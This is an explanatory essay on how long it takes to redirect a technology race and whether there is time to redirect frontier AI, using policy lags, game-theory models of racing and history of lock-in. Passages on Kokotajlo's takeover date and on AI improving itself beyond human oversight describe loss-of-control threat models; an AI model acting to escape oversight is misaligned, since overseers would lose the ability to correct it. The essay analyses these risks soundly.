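# How long it takes to redirect a technological race, and whether there is time to redirect advanced AI

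## What does it take to redirect a technology race, and how can the time needed be compared with the time available?

A technology race is a competition in which several firms or states develop the same technology, each fearing what it would lose by coming second. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons and then to put people into space, and drug companies race each other to patents. Racing can speed up invention, but it can also push competitors to take risks they would otherwise refuse. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from the tension between what firms, laboratories or states may gain by being first to develop, deploy or control a technology and the pressure this puts on them to accept more danger. Sometimes people decide during a race that it is heading somewhere bad. The questions are then how long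 it takes to redirect the race and whether harm will come first.

### Slowing, stopping and changing the aim

Redirecting a race means getting all the main competitors to slow down, stop or change what they are aiming at. All three are current proposals for artificial intelligence.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for "pacing", which means slowing the growth in what AI models can do so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Pacing would not halt training or technical progress, as a pause would for a time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, goes further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances until development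 can proceed without catastrophic risk, while people keep the AI applications that are already safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

A technology race can be redirected by changing what counts as winning, without changing its speed. Amodei's version is a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. To encourage this, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done so, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is the word of someone in the race.

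The phrase "all the main competitors" matters because a single company can leave a race quickly without changing where the race is going. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one laboratory, including its own, would do little except change who the front-runner is. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other.

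The obstacle to redirecting a technology race is inertia, meaning whatever keeps a course of development going after people have reason to change it. Inertia can come from money already spent, contracts, habits, laws written for an earlier situation, or fear of a rival who will not stop.

### The AI race in December 2026

A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. They are racing to win market share and attract investors' money, as Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and Chinese developers are trying to catch up, as Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*. Part of the speed comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Anthropic reported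 that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its successor with no human help, had not arrived. Some people fear that it would let AI advance faster than anyone could understand and control it, so that mistakes in one generation of models would compound in the next until no one could correct them. Company heads have themselves called for a slower pace, and Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

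### Response time as the sum of four lags

Response time is the time from the first usable sign of a problem to when a correction takes effect. It helps to break this into parts, using a method from economics.

Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, considered whether governments should fight recessions case by case or rely on automatic rules, under which tax receipts fall and unemployment benefits rise without new decisions. Friedman's argument for the rules depended on delay, which he divided into three parts: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. The second part includes both deciding what to do and doing the administrative work. These can take very different lengths of time in a technology race, so separating them is useful and gives four lags.

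The recognition lag is the time it takes to see the problem. An economy can be in trouble for several months before anyone realises it, according to the Lumen Learning textbook chapter *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*. The decision lag is the time it takes to agree what to do. A legislature that knows there is a slump may still spend a session arguing over whose taxes to cut. The implementation lag is the time it takes to put the decision in place. Friedman pointed out that even if a government had chosen its tax changes in advance, it would still need time to print or circulate new forms, inform taxpayers and officials, and let them adjust their procedures. The effect lag is the time it takes for the measure to work. A central bank can act within days of spotting a problem, but a year or more may pass before its action affects spending in the wider economy.

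Friedman observed that the policies quickest to adopt may be the slowest to work. A central bank can buy bonds at once, but Friedman expected the results to take longest to show. Public spending takes far longer to start, but then employs people almost immediately. The analysis was, as Friedman said, "highly conjectural", but it is still a good reason to distrust any estimate of response time that stops when a policy is adopted.

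A late correction can also be worse than none. If stimulus meant to steady the economy arrives after it has recovered, the policy feeds the next boom and becomes another random shock. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) lists these lags, along with our limited ability to predict a policy's effects, among critics' objections to active economic management.

Inertia can lengthen any of the four. Friedman, in a passage reproduced by AIER, an American economics institute, blamed inertia and political considerations for governments' reluctance to reverse policies that had turned out to be wrong. People who have begun to doubt a race they are in face a similar situation, because they have to undo an earlier choice as well as make a new one.

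When the scheme is applied to AI, recognition looks like a serious problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe AI systems that are rapidly becoming more capable while evidence on their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". For AI that controls robots and other machines, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) divides the delay differently, into observational, institutional and distributive lags, which are roughly the times taken to notice the change, respond to it, and help the people it hurts. The paper also proposes that governments track quantities such as how late reports come in and how long institutions take to respond. These measurements would be very useful, but so far they are only a proposal, and the paper acknowledges that direct evidence of such machines in use remains limited.

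### Time available and the point of no return

The time available runs from that same first usable sign to the point of no return, after which a correction can no longer prevent the feared outcome. The time needed and the time available can be compared because both are measured from the same starting point.

The point of no return can come long before the harm, so people who wait for the harm before acting may be too late. *Climate tipping points* (Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, 2019) reports that one part of the West Antarctic ice sheet may already be retreating irreversibly. Its collapse could destabilise the rest of the ice sheet and raise the sea by about three metres over centuries to millennia.

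The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the same argument about AI in *The date of AI Takeover*. He wrote that the date that matters for planning is the day people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which might come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined to its laboratory, but nobody knows how to make it safe, other developers are about to build their own, and there is too little time left to convince them of the danger. He also allows that people may lose their influence gradually over several years rather than on a single day.

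In that example, it is already "too late" because persuading the other developers would take longer than the time remaining, so Kokotajlo's date includes a response time. It is clearer to separate the point of no return from the last day on which a correction could start and still finish before it. This second date is earlier by the full response time. If a correction takes ten years and the point of no return is twelve years away, people have two years in which to begin.

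A related puzzle concerns political will. An essay discussed on the web forum LessWrong, under the title *AI timelines and points of no return*, describes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn the AI systems off but there is not enough geopolitical will left to do it. A commenter objected that will can vanish and come back, so in what sense is this a point of no return? The objection seems right. If a correction would still work once adopted, then a lack of will belongs in the decision lag, where it makes the response longer. Counting it as a shorter deadline too would be counting it twice. (If the will could never return, the essay's label would be fair.)

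### Will the correction arrive in time?

A correction arrives in time only if the time needed to respond (N) is less than the time available (T).

People in other fields have made much the same comparison. Lenton and colleagues define urgency as reaction time divided by the intervention time left, and write that if the ratio is above one, "we have lost control". For the climate, they put the reaction time, the time to reach net zero emissions, at 30 years at best, and argue that the time left to prevent tipping could already have shrunk towards zero. Even then, we might still have some control over how fast the damage builds up, so they do not conclude that action is pointless. If N is greater than T, a particular outcome can no longer be prevented, but other things may still be worth saving.

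Cryptographers also compare the time needed with the time available. Organisations need to replace today's encryption before someone builds a quantum computer able to break it. The International Risk Podcast's *Not If, But When* describes a test named after Dr Mosca. An organisation is already behind if the number of years its data must stay secret, plus the number of years the replacement will take, exceeds the number of years until such a computer exists. Mosca does not claim to know when that will be, but puts the chance at 10% within five years and around 30% within ten. Such expectations can also shift suddenly. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 3 December 2026) reported that eight large technology companies and the US government were urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, amid recent advances in cryptography.

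Nobody knows how long it would take to redirect AI (N), because nobody has redirected this race before. The time available (T) is also unknown, because it depends on how fast AI advances and where the point of no return lies. Since we can't say for certain whether N is smaller than T, the useful quantity is the probability that it is.

The numbers in this example are invented, only to show the arithmetic. Suppose T is 2, 5 or 15 years, with chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and N is 1, 4 or 10 years, with chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose also that T and N are independent, so that learning one would not change the chances for the other. The chance of each combination is then the product of the two chances.

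| | N = 1 year (0.2) | N = 4 years (0.5) | N = 10 years (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 years (0.3) | 0.06, in time | 0.15, late | 0.09, late |
| T = 5 years (0.4) | 0.08, in time | 0.20, in time | 0.12, late |
| T = 15 years (0.3) | 0.06, in time | 0.15, in time | 0.09, in time |

The cells marked "in time" add up to 0.64, so the correction has a 64% chance of coming in time and a 36% chance of coming too late. Comparing only the averages would make the outlook seem better, because the average T is 7.1 years and the average N is 5.2, a margin of almost two years.

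If everyone waits two years before starting, the response finishes after 3, 6 or 12 years instead of 1, 4 or 10, while the point of no return stays where it was. Two cells change from "in time" to "late", the one with T = 2 and N = 1 (probability 0.06) and the one with T = 5 and N = 4 (probability 0.20), so the chance of being in time falls to 38%. About three-quarters of that loss comes from the second cell, where a prompt start would have finished with a year to spare. If T is 15 years, the delay makes no difference, and if T is 2 years, the response would probably have been late anyway.

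This result depends heavily on the assumption that N and T are independent, which is doubtful for AI. Fast progress might frighten people into acting fast, so that N would be short when T was short. Pairing short Ts with short Ns as far as possible, while keeping every individual probability in the example the same, raises the chance of being in time to 90%. The least favourable pairing lowers it to 40%. So two people could agree on the odds for N and on the odds for T and still disagree badly about whether there is time.

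Three questions remain open: how large N is, how large T is, and whether people can change either of them. Past changes of direction offer some evidence about N, if they resemble this one. Forecasts of AI progress differ widely, so T is uncertain too. Amodei's case for pacing depends on the third question. He hopes that slowing down would give researchers an extra year or two to make models safer before they reach critical levels of capability. In the invented example, two more years of T would exactly cancel the late start and bring the chance back to 64%. But an agreement to slow down is itself a correction, so people would first have to see the need for it, agree on it, put it in place and wait for it to work.

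## Why do rivals keep racing when they say they would rather slow down?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. By September more people were saying the same thing. When Amodei called for pacing, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) agreed within a day, according to Martin (2026) in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Their companies still kept building more capable models.

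Rivals may not mean it when they say they would rather slow down. Some commentators suspect that their warnings are advertising, or a bid for regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is decent evidence that the company heads believe in the danger, but weaker evidence about how much money they would give up to avoid it.

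But even sincere people can end up racing. Suppose a company's leaders think the race is dangerous and slow down alone. Customers and investors move to a faster rival that is still building the technology they feared, so the company loses business and the danger hardly falls. The rival's leaders can reason the same way, and if each side expects the other to keep racing, both do.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

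Whether a rival's promise to slow down would change a company's decision depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose two companies each choose to race or to slow down, with invented numbers for their earnings. If there is no disaster, each earns 6 when both slow down and 4 when both race, since they spend more and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. A disaster can happen only if at least one company races, and it wipes out both companies' earnings. The table shows each company's expected earnings when the chance of disaster from racing is 10% and when it is 50%.

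| | Rival slows (10% danger) | Rival races (10% danger) | Rival slows (50% danger) | Rival races (50% danger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 6 | 1.8 | 6 | 1 |
| Company races | 7.2 | 3.6 | 4 | 2 |

At 10% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whether its rival slows (7.2 rather than 6) or races (3.6 rather than 1.8). So both race and get 3.6, although each would get 6 if both slowed. Even a fully reliable promise from the rival to slow would not stop a side from racing, because racing against a slow rival gives it the best outcome.

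When the chance of disaster is 50%, the race is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all keep to their posts, while each is tempted to run off after a hare. A company does best by slowing if its rival slows (6 against 4) and by racing if its rival races (2 against 1). It is still stable for both to race, but it is also stable for both to slow. With these earnings, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes 25%.

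In this example, slowing down is never better than racing against a rival who is certain to race, no matter how great the danger, because the rival brings on the disaster anyway. At a 99% chance of disaster, racing is worth 0.04 and slowing 0.02. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for races in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage, finding that the players race however large the shared catastrophe is. In a stag hunt, though, the rival is not certain to race, because its choice depends on what it expects the other side to do.

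Martin describes the AI companies' situation as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", but explains that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company with that assurance would take advantage itself. Wanting assurance is more like a stag hunt, and so is Hassabis's answer, taken literally. (Of course, a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to talk this way too.)

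The difference strongly affects how fast a race can turn. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs to stop the racing. At 10% danger, a penalty for racing of more than 1.8 would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival did, and a penalty between 1.2 and 1.8 would turn the game into a stag hunt. But penalties need a law or a treaty, inspectors who can detect racing, and an authority that both companies expect to punish it. Putting these in place makes the decision and implementation lags long.

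In a stag hunt, only the rivals' expectations of each other have to change. At 50% danger, a company should slow down if it puts the chance *p* of its rival slowing above one third, because 6*p* + (1 − *p*) is then greater than 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*). At 30% danger, it would need to be 78% sure. Both companies could slow down within weeks once each was confident enough that the other would, but without that confidence the race could continue for years.

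Both companies also have to see the danger. If one puts it at 50% and the other at 10%, the less worried company will race whatever happens, and the worried one, knowing this, will race too. In a model from RAND, an American research organisation, incentives similarly favour acceleration until competitors have ways to coordinate that are based on common knowledge of the risks.

### How teams trade safety for speed

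A company is more likely to skip a test or shorten a review than to choose outright between racing and slowing down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the AI works with probability *s* and there is a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

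A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n* from the extra risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

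Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting μ = 2 in all three formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
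| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own to stay ahead. But extra teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own strength, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

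Some changes reduce the danger in this model, such as merging teams or building trust between them. But the model doesn't represent time, so teams cannot watch a rival slow down and then respond. It therefore explains why racing is dangerous much better than it explains how long it takes to redirect a race.

### What changes when rivals can watch each other

In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms advances its technology over time until it chooses to stop for good. Every advance at the frontier carries some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Stopping removes the risk of going further, and the firms keep earning from what they have already built.

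A firm that assumes its rival won't advance keeps going as long as the next step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the risk of ruin it adds. If another month of development would raise profits by 3% and bring a 1% chance of ruin, the firm continues. As the technology advances, the added risk may come to exceed the gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the firms see each other's decisions immediately, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

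This gets much worse when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long, a firm that stops alone won't see its rival follow in time, and both may keep racing until disaster. In a version of the model where each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, low trust always leads to ruin, while moderate trust can lead to either ruin or an immediate stop. Faster detection can backfire for a while, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

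This result is consistent with the earlier finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of knowledge. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how strong their rivals are and can respond only by cutting more corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing, so they can respond by doing the same. Both results could hold for AI. Published test scores might intensify the race, while inspections of training runs might ease it.

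*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can also pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the most capable model gets ahead of it. In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while a leader goes a chosen distance past the safe level and then waits. The leader reduces the danger by waiting, which neither company in the payoff table can do on its own because neither has a lead. When the risk is low, racing is stable but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk, pacing is stable but racing is not.

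Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety research keeps up with almost the fastest possible development. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide a new model for a fixed time before releasing it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. AI companies have internal models ahead of the ones they sell, so a competitor's recognition lag includes the time those models stay hidden.

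### What the companies stood to lose in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list on the stock market at valuations above a trillion dollars, according to Martin. AI shares fell in the week after the calls for restraint. Companies can resist this financial pressure, since Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said that safety concerns would delay its listing. Martin also cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of American GDP the following year, so a decision that hurt these companies could hurt the whole economy.

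Investors can change which game the companies are playing. In the payoff table, at 50% danger, slowing together was worth 6 to each company. If investors marked both companies down until slowing together was worth only 3.5, racing against a slow rival, at 4, would again be worth more, and the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. One week of falling share prices is too little evidence to judge whether investors would go that far.

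The leads are also short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company that stops for longer than its lead expects to fall behind. An American agreement that left out China would run into the same problem a little later.

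### The security dilemma between states

American officials talk about China in these terms. Vice President Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. Defense Secretary Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose aims do not quite match ours. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect these and similar remarks, including one from Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. They argue that such talk helps to produce the race it describes.

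Rivals keep racing because of what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. One state takes measures to defend itself, another sees them as a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who gave the classic account in the 1970s, argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to meet the second condition, since a model that finds weaknesses in software can help to repair them or to exploit them, and a government cannot easily prove that it built such a model only for repairs.

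This is a problem for the argument that a country should race because its rival will race anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes the rival more likely to race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) If so, whether the rival races depends partly on whether the country itself does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. That is possible if they are in a stag hunt, but each country would still have to believe that the others thought they were in one too.

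### Is it really a race?

Arbel and Tokson also think "race" is the wrong word. A race has a finish line, and they see none in AI, where countries will keep accumulating capabilities and no one can win for good without permanently disabling the other side. Leads are also hard to keep. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But competitors could see that the approach succeeded, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but they attribute this to factories and practical know-how, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm.

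Scott Alexander had made a related argument in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5. Edison got rich from electricity, but every developed country has it today, so nobody really won a race for it. Similarly, being two years behind in AI would normally mean having slightly worse AI. Alexander allowed an exception for a "fast takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight. In that case, the winner would also have no time to correct its AI's mistakes, so winning would be terrible.

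As advice to governments, this holds up fairly well. It does not explain away the companies' behaviour, because people can race without a finish line. In *Racing to Ruin* there is no final prize. A firm earns a little more at each moment if it is ahead and a little less if it is behind, and that can be enough to keep both going. Leaks cut both ways, too. They make a lead worth less, so slowing down costs less, but they also help followers catch up with a company that has slowed. (If the followers mostly copy the leader, though, stopping the leader would slow them as well.)

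The exception is also harder to dismiss than it was. Alexander was "pretty skeptical" of a fast takeoff, and Arbel and Tokson, writing in May 2026, expected self-improving AI to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. By September the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slowdown because, they said, AI was approaching the point where it might improve itself without human oversight. If they are right, a lead could matter enormously, and even if they are wrong, they may still race because they believe it. A race that rests on belief can be redirected quickly, provided both sides change their minds at about the same time.

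### Should one company stop alone?

In November 2026 Alexander's essay *Against SURA* started an argument about whether one company should stop without waiting for the others. It criticised a position he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". On this view, companies and countries that take the danger seriously should stop whether or not anyone follows, and their employees should quit.

Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, governments included, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he does not think that those companies should drop out and leave the race to others. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he compares dropping out to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees: if the leaders paused,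 trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.)

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks this attacks a strawman. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop its work on new capabilities, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if others don't follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, so it could begin much sooner than under a general agreement. Alexander's supporters might say that "we will pause if you pause" is easier to ask for. Irving disagrees because it would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do.

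The payoff table shows why being able to resume matters. At 50% danger, with both companies racing, each expects a payoff of 2. A company that stops for good gets 6 if its rival follows and 1 if not, so it needs more than a 20% chance that the rival will follow. If it can resume after a short trial, and a failed trial lowers its payoff by only 0.1, a chance of about 2.5% is enough. At 10% danger a trial doesn't help, because the rival gets a higher payoff by continuing to race. Irving's proposal is therefore a good one if the rivals are in a stag hunt and can see that the pause is real. Otherwise, the company that pauses slightly lowers its own payoff and the race continues.

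Alexander's fallback, which he calls Plan C, also has a timing problem. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises it as a plan for safety-minded companies to race ahead, pause together when AI is about to become dangerously superhuman, work on making one system safe, and release it just before anyone else catches up. Buterin objects that in practice this is the same as companies racing to win because they believe they are the good guys. A rival who sees a company speeding up has little reason to believe that it means to stop later. The companies would also have to agree on a pause, carry it out and finish the safety work within their lead, which is less than a year over China on Amodei's figures. Alexander accepts some risk that they will fail to agree.

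Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, grants that a global pause probably won't happen, so the fallback matters. But he thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look, and that reasonable forms of unilateral stopping probably help the fallback too. He thinks a company that stops should also tell everyone else to stop. This seems right, since a silent stop does little to change what rivals expect.

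Getting China to follow would be harder. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then negotiating. If China seems determined to race anyway, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. This is close to Irving's conditional pause, with governments in place of companies. But such negotiations have a long decision lag, and nobody knows whether the lead would last until they ended.

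There is little evidence yet on whether rivals would follow a company that slowed down. In September, rivals took a day to agree in words. Anthropic's training delay, which Amodei announced about eleven weeks later, doesn't really test whether they would act, because he explained it as a way to improve the company's security and alignment and did not make resuming depend on what others did. Lifland's group estimates that a six-week training delay of this kind, with other research continuing, puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. So if one company stops training for a few weeks, almost all the time gained would have to come from others stopping too.

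## Why do markets and institutions resist a change of direction?

Even if the rivals in a race came to trust one another and agreed to slow down, governments and the rivals' customers, lenders and suppliers would already have made plans around the old course. Many of them would lose money or power if it changed. Economists and historians have studied this kind of inertia in typewriters, railways and power stations.

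### How a market locks in

In many markets, a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. As the use of hydroelectric power grows, for example, builders run out of good dam sites and each new dam costs more. Other technologies become more attractive with adoption, because makers learn from experience or because users benefit from having other users, as with telephones. Economists call this increasing returns. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that increasing returns can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the best one.

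In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert gives an example in which a buyer gets a benefit of 10 from the preferred technology or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier buyer of the same technology. At first everyone buys what they prefer, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. Once either technology is more than 20 buyers ahead, its popularity outweighs any preference for the other, and everyone buys it from then on. It takes 441 buyers, on average, for one technology to get that far ahead, and A and B are equally likely to do so.

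This outcome is path dependent, meaning it depends on the order of past events as well as on present tastes and costs. It is also a case of lock-in, where earlier choices make it very costly to switch, even to something better.

Lock-in becomes harder to escape the longer people wait. When A is 21 buyers ahead, a subsidy to B of just over 0.1 per buyer would win back the people who prefer B. Fifty buyers later, the subsidy would have to be over 5.1. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, warned that a government trying to keep both technologies alive has little room for error, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one can drive out the leader instead.

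A market can also lock in to the worse technology without bad luck. Suppose every buyer has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to a buyer, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, while technology B is worth 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after, because A's value keeps rising while B's stays at 4. Yet if there are more than 61 buyers, their total benefit would have been greater had they all chosen B.

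The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that the model leaves out people who can profit from foresight. A firm that owned B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. With the figures above, discounts totaling about 63 would attract the first 20 buyers, and after that B would sell without discounts. This is a good objection, but a firm that starts later needs larger discounts. If 50 people have already adopted A, the total is about 207. Somebody also has to know that B will turn out better, and Puffert points out that people seldom know this about a new technology.

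### The argument over QWERTY

The standard example of lock-in is the keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in the 1870s partly to stop the metal arms of an early typewriter from jamming. Other designs soon avoided the jamming, and at the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. But when touch typing arrived late in that decade, it was taught on QWERTY. Firms bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, which gave more typists a reason to learn QWERTY. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

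David gives three reasons for this. The layout a typist has memorized must match the machine, the whole system gets cheaper as more people use it, and an investment in skill is hard to undo. By then it was cheap to change a keyboard but expensive to retrain a typist, so manufacturers fitted their machines to the layout typists already knew.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative keyboard. The main evidence against this was a wartime US Navy experiment on the rival Dvorak keyboard, which supposedly showed that retraining a typist would pay for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis described the study in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak became 75% faster, while eighteen retrained on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the experimenters measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first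 test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. A later investigator reported that August Dvorak, who held the patent on the rival keyboard, had run the experiment.

More careful studies give Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets and found none. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their view that the danger of lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. Puffert notes, however, that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won because typing schools taught it first. Both sides could be right, since QWERTY may have won by accident and the loss may still be too small to be worth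 correcting. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) adds that in 1873 the layout was close to the best available solution to a serious but temporary problem.

This weakens QWERTY as an example of market failure, but it matters less for redirecting a technology. People usually want to redirect a technology because they have learned that it does harm or because the world has changed since they chose it, not because a better product lost. Arthur thought that in the most common real case, a technology suits the conditions when people adopt it, but by the time those conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it.

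Liebowitz and Margolis also suggest that switching is easier when people can keep the equipment they already own. Computer users left the DOS operating system for Windows, which ran on their existing hardware, in huge numbers, but few of them moved to the Macintosh, which meant discarding much of that hardware.

### Momentum and carbon lock-in

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power, used the phrase "technological momentum" for the tendency of a large, established technology to keep going in the same direction. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that Hughes thought a technology's course depended on social pressures as well as on what was technically possible. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) counted investment banks, university departments, regulators and public opinion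 as parts of the power system, along with the turbines.

Established firms are one source of this momentum. Hughes found that Elmer Sperry, an American inventor, rarely met a manufacturer willing to give up a product line it had invested heavily in, so he often had to found a new company as well as invent a new device.

Law can also make a system resist change. Early in the twentieth century Chicago had a single, cheap electricity supply, while London had 65 electrical utilities and 49 different types of supply system. A Londoner might use one kind of electricity to make toast, another at the office and a third to read at home. Everyone could see the problem, and Britain's engineers, who were as good as any, wanted larger systems. The problem continued because from 1882 Parliament had passed a series of laws that kept supply within the boundaries of local governments, which did not want to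 lose control of it.

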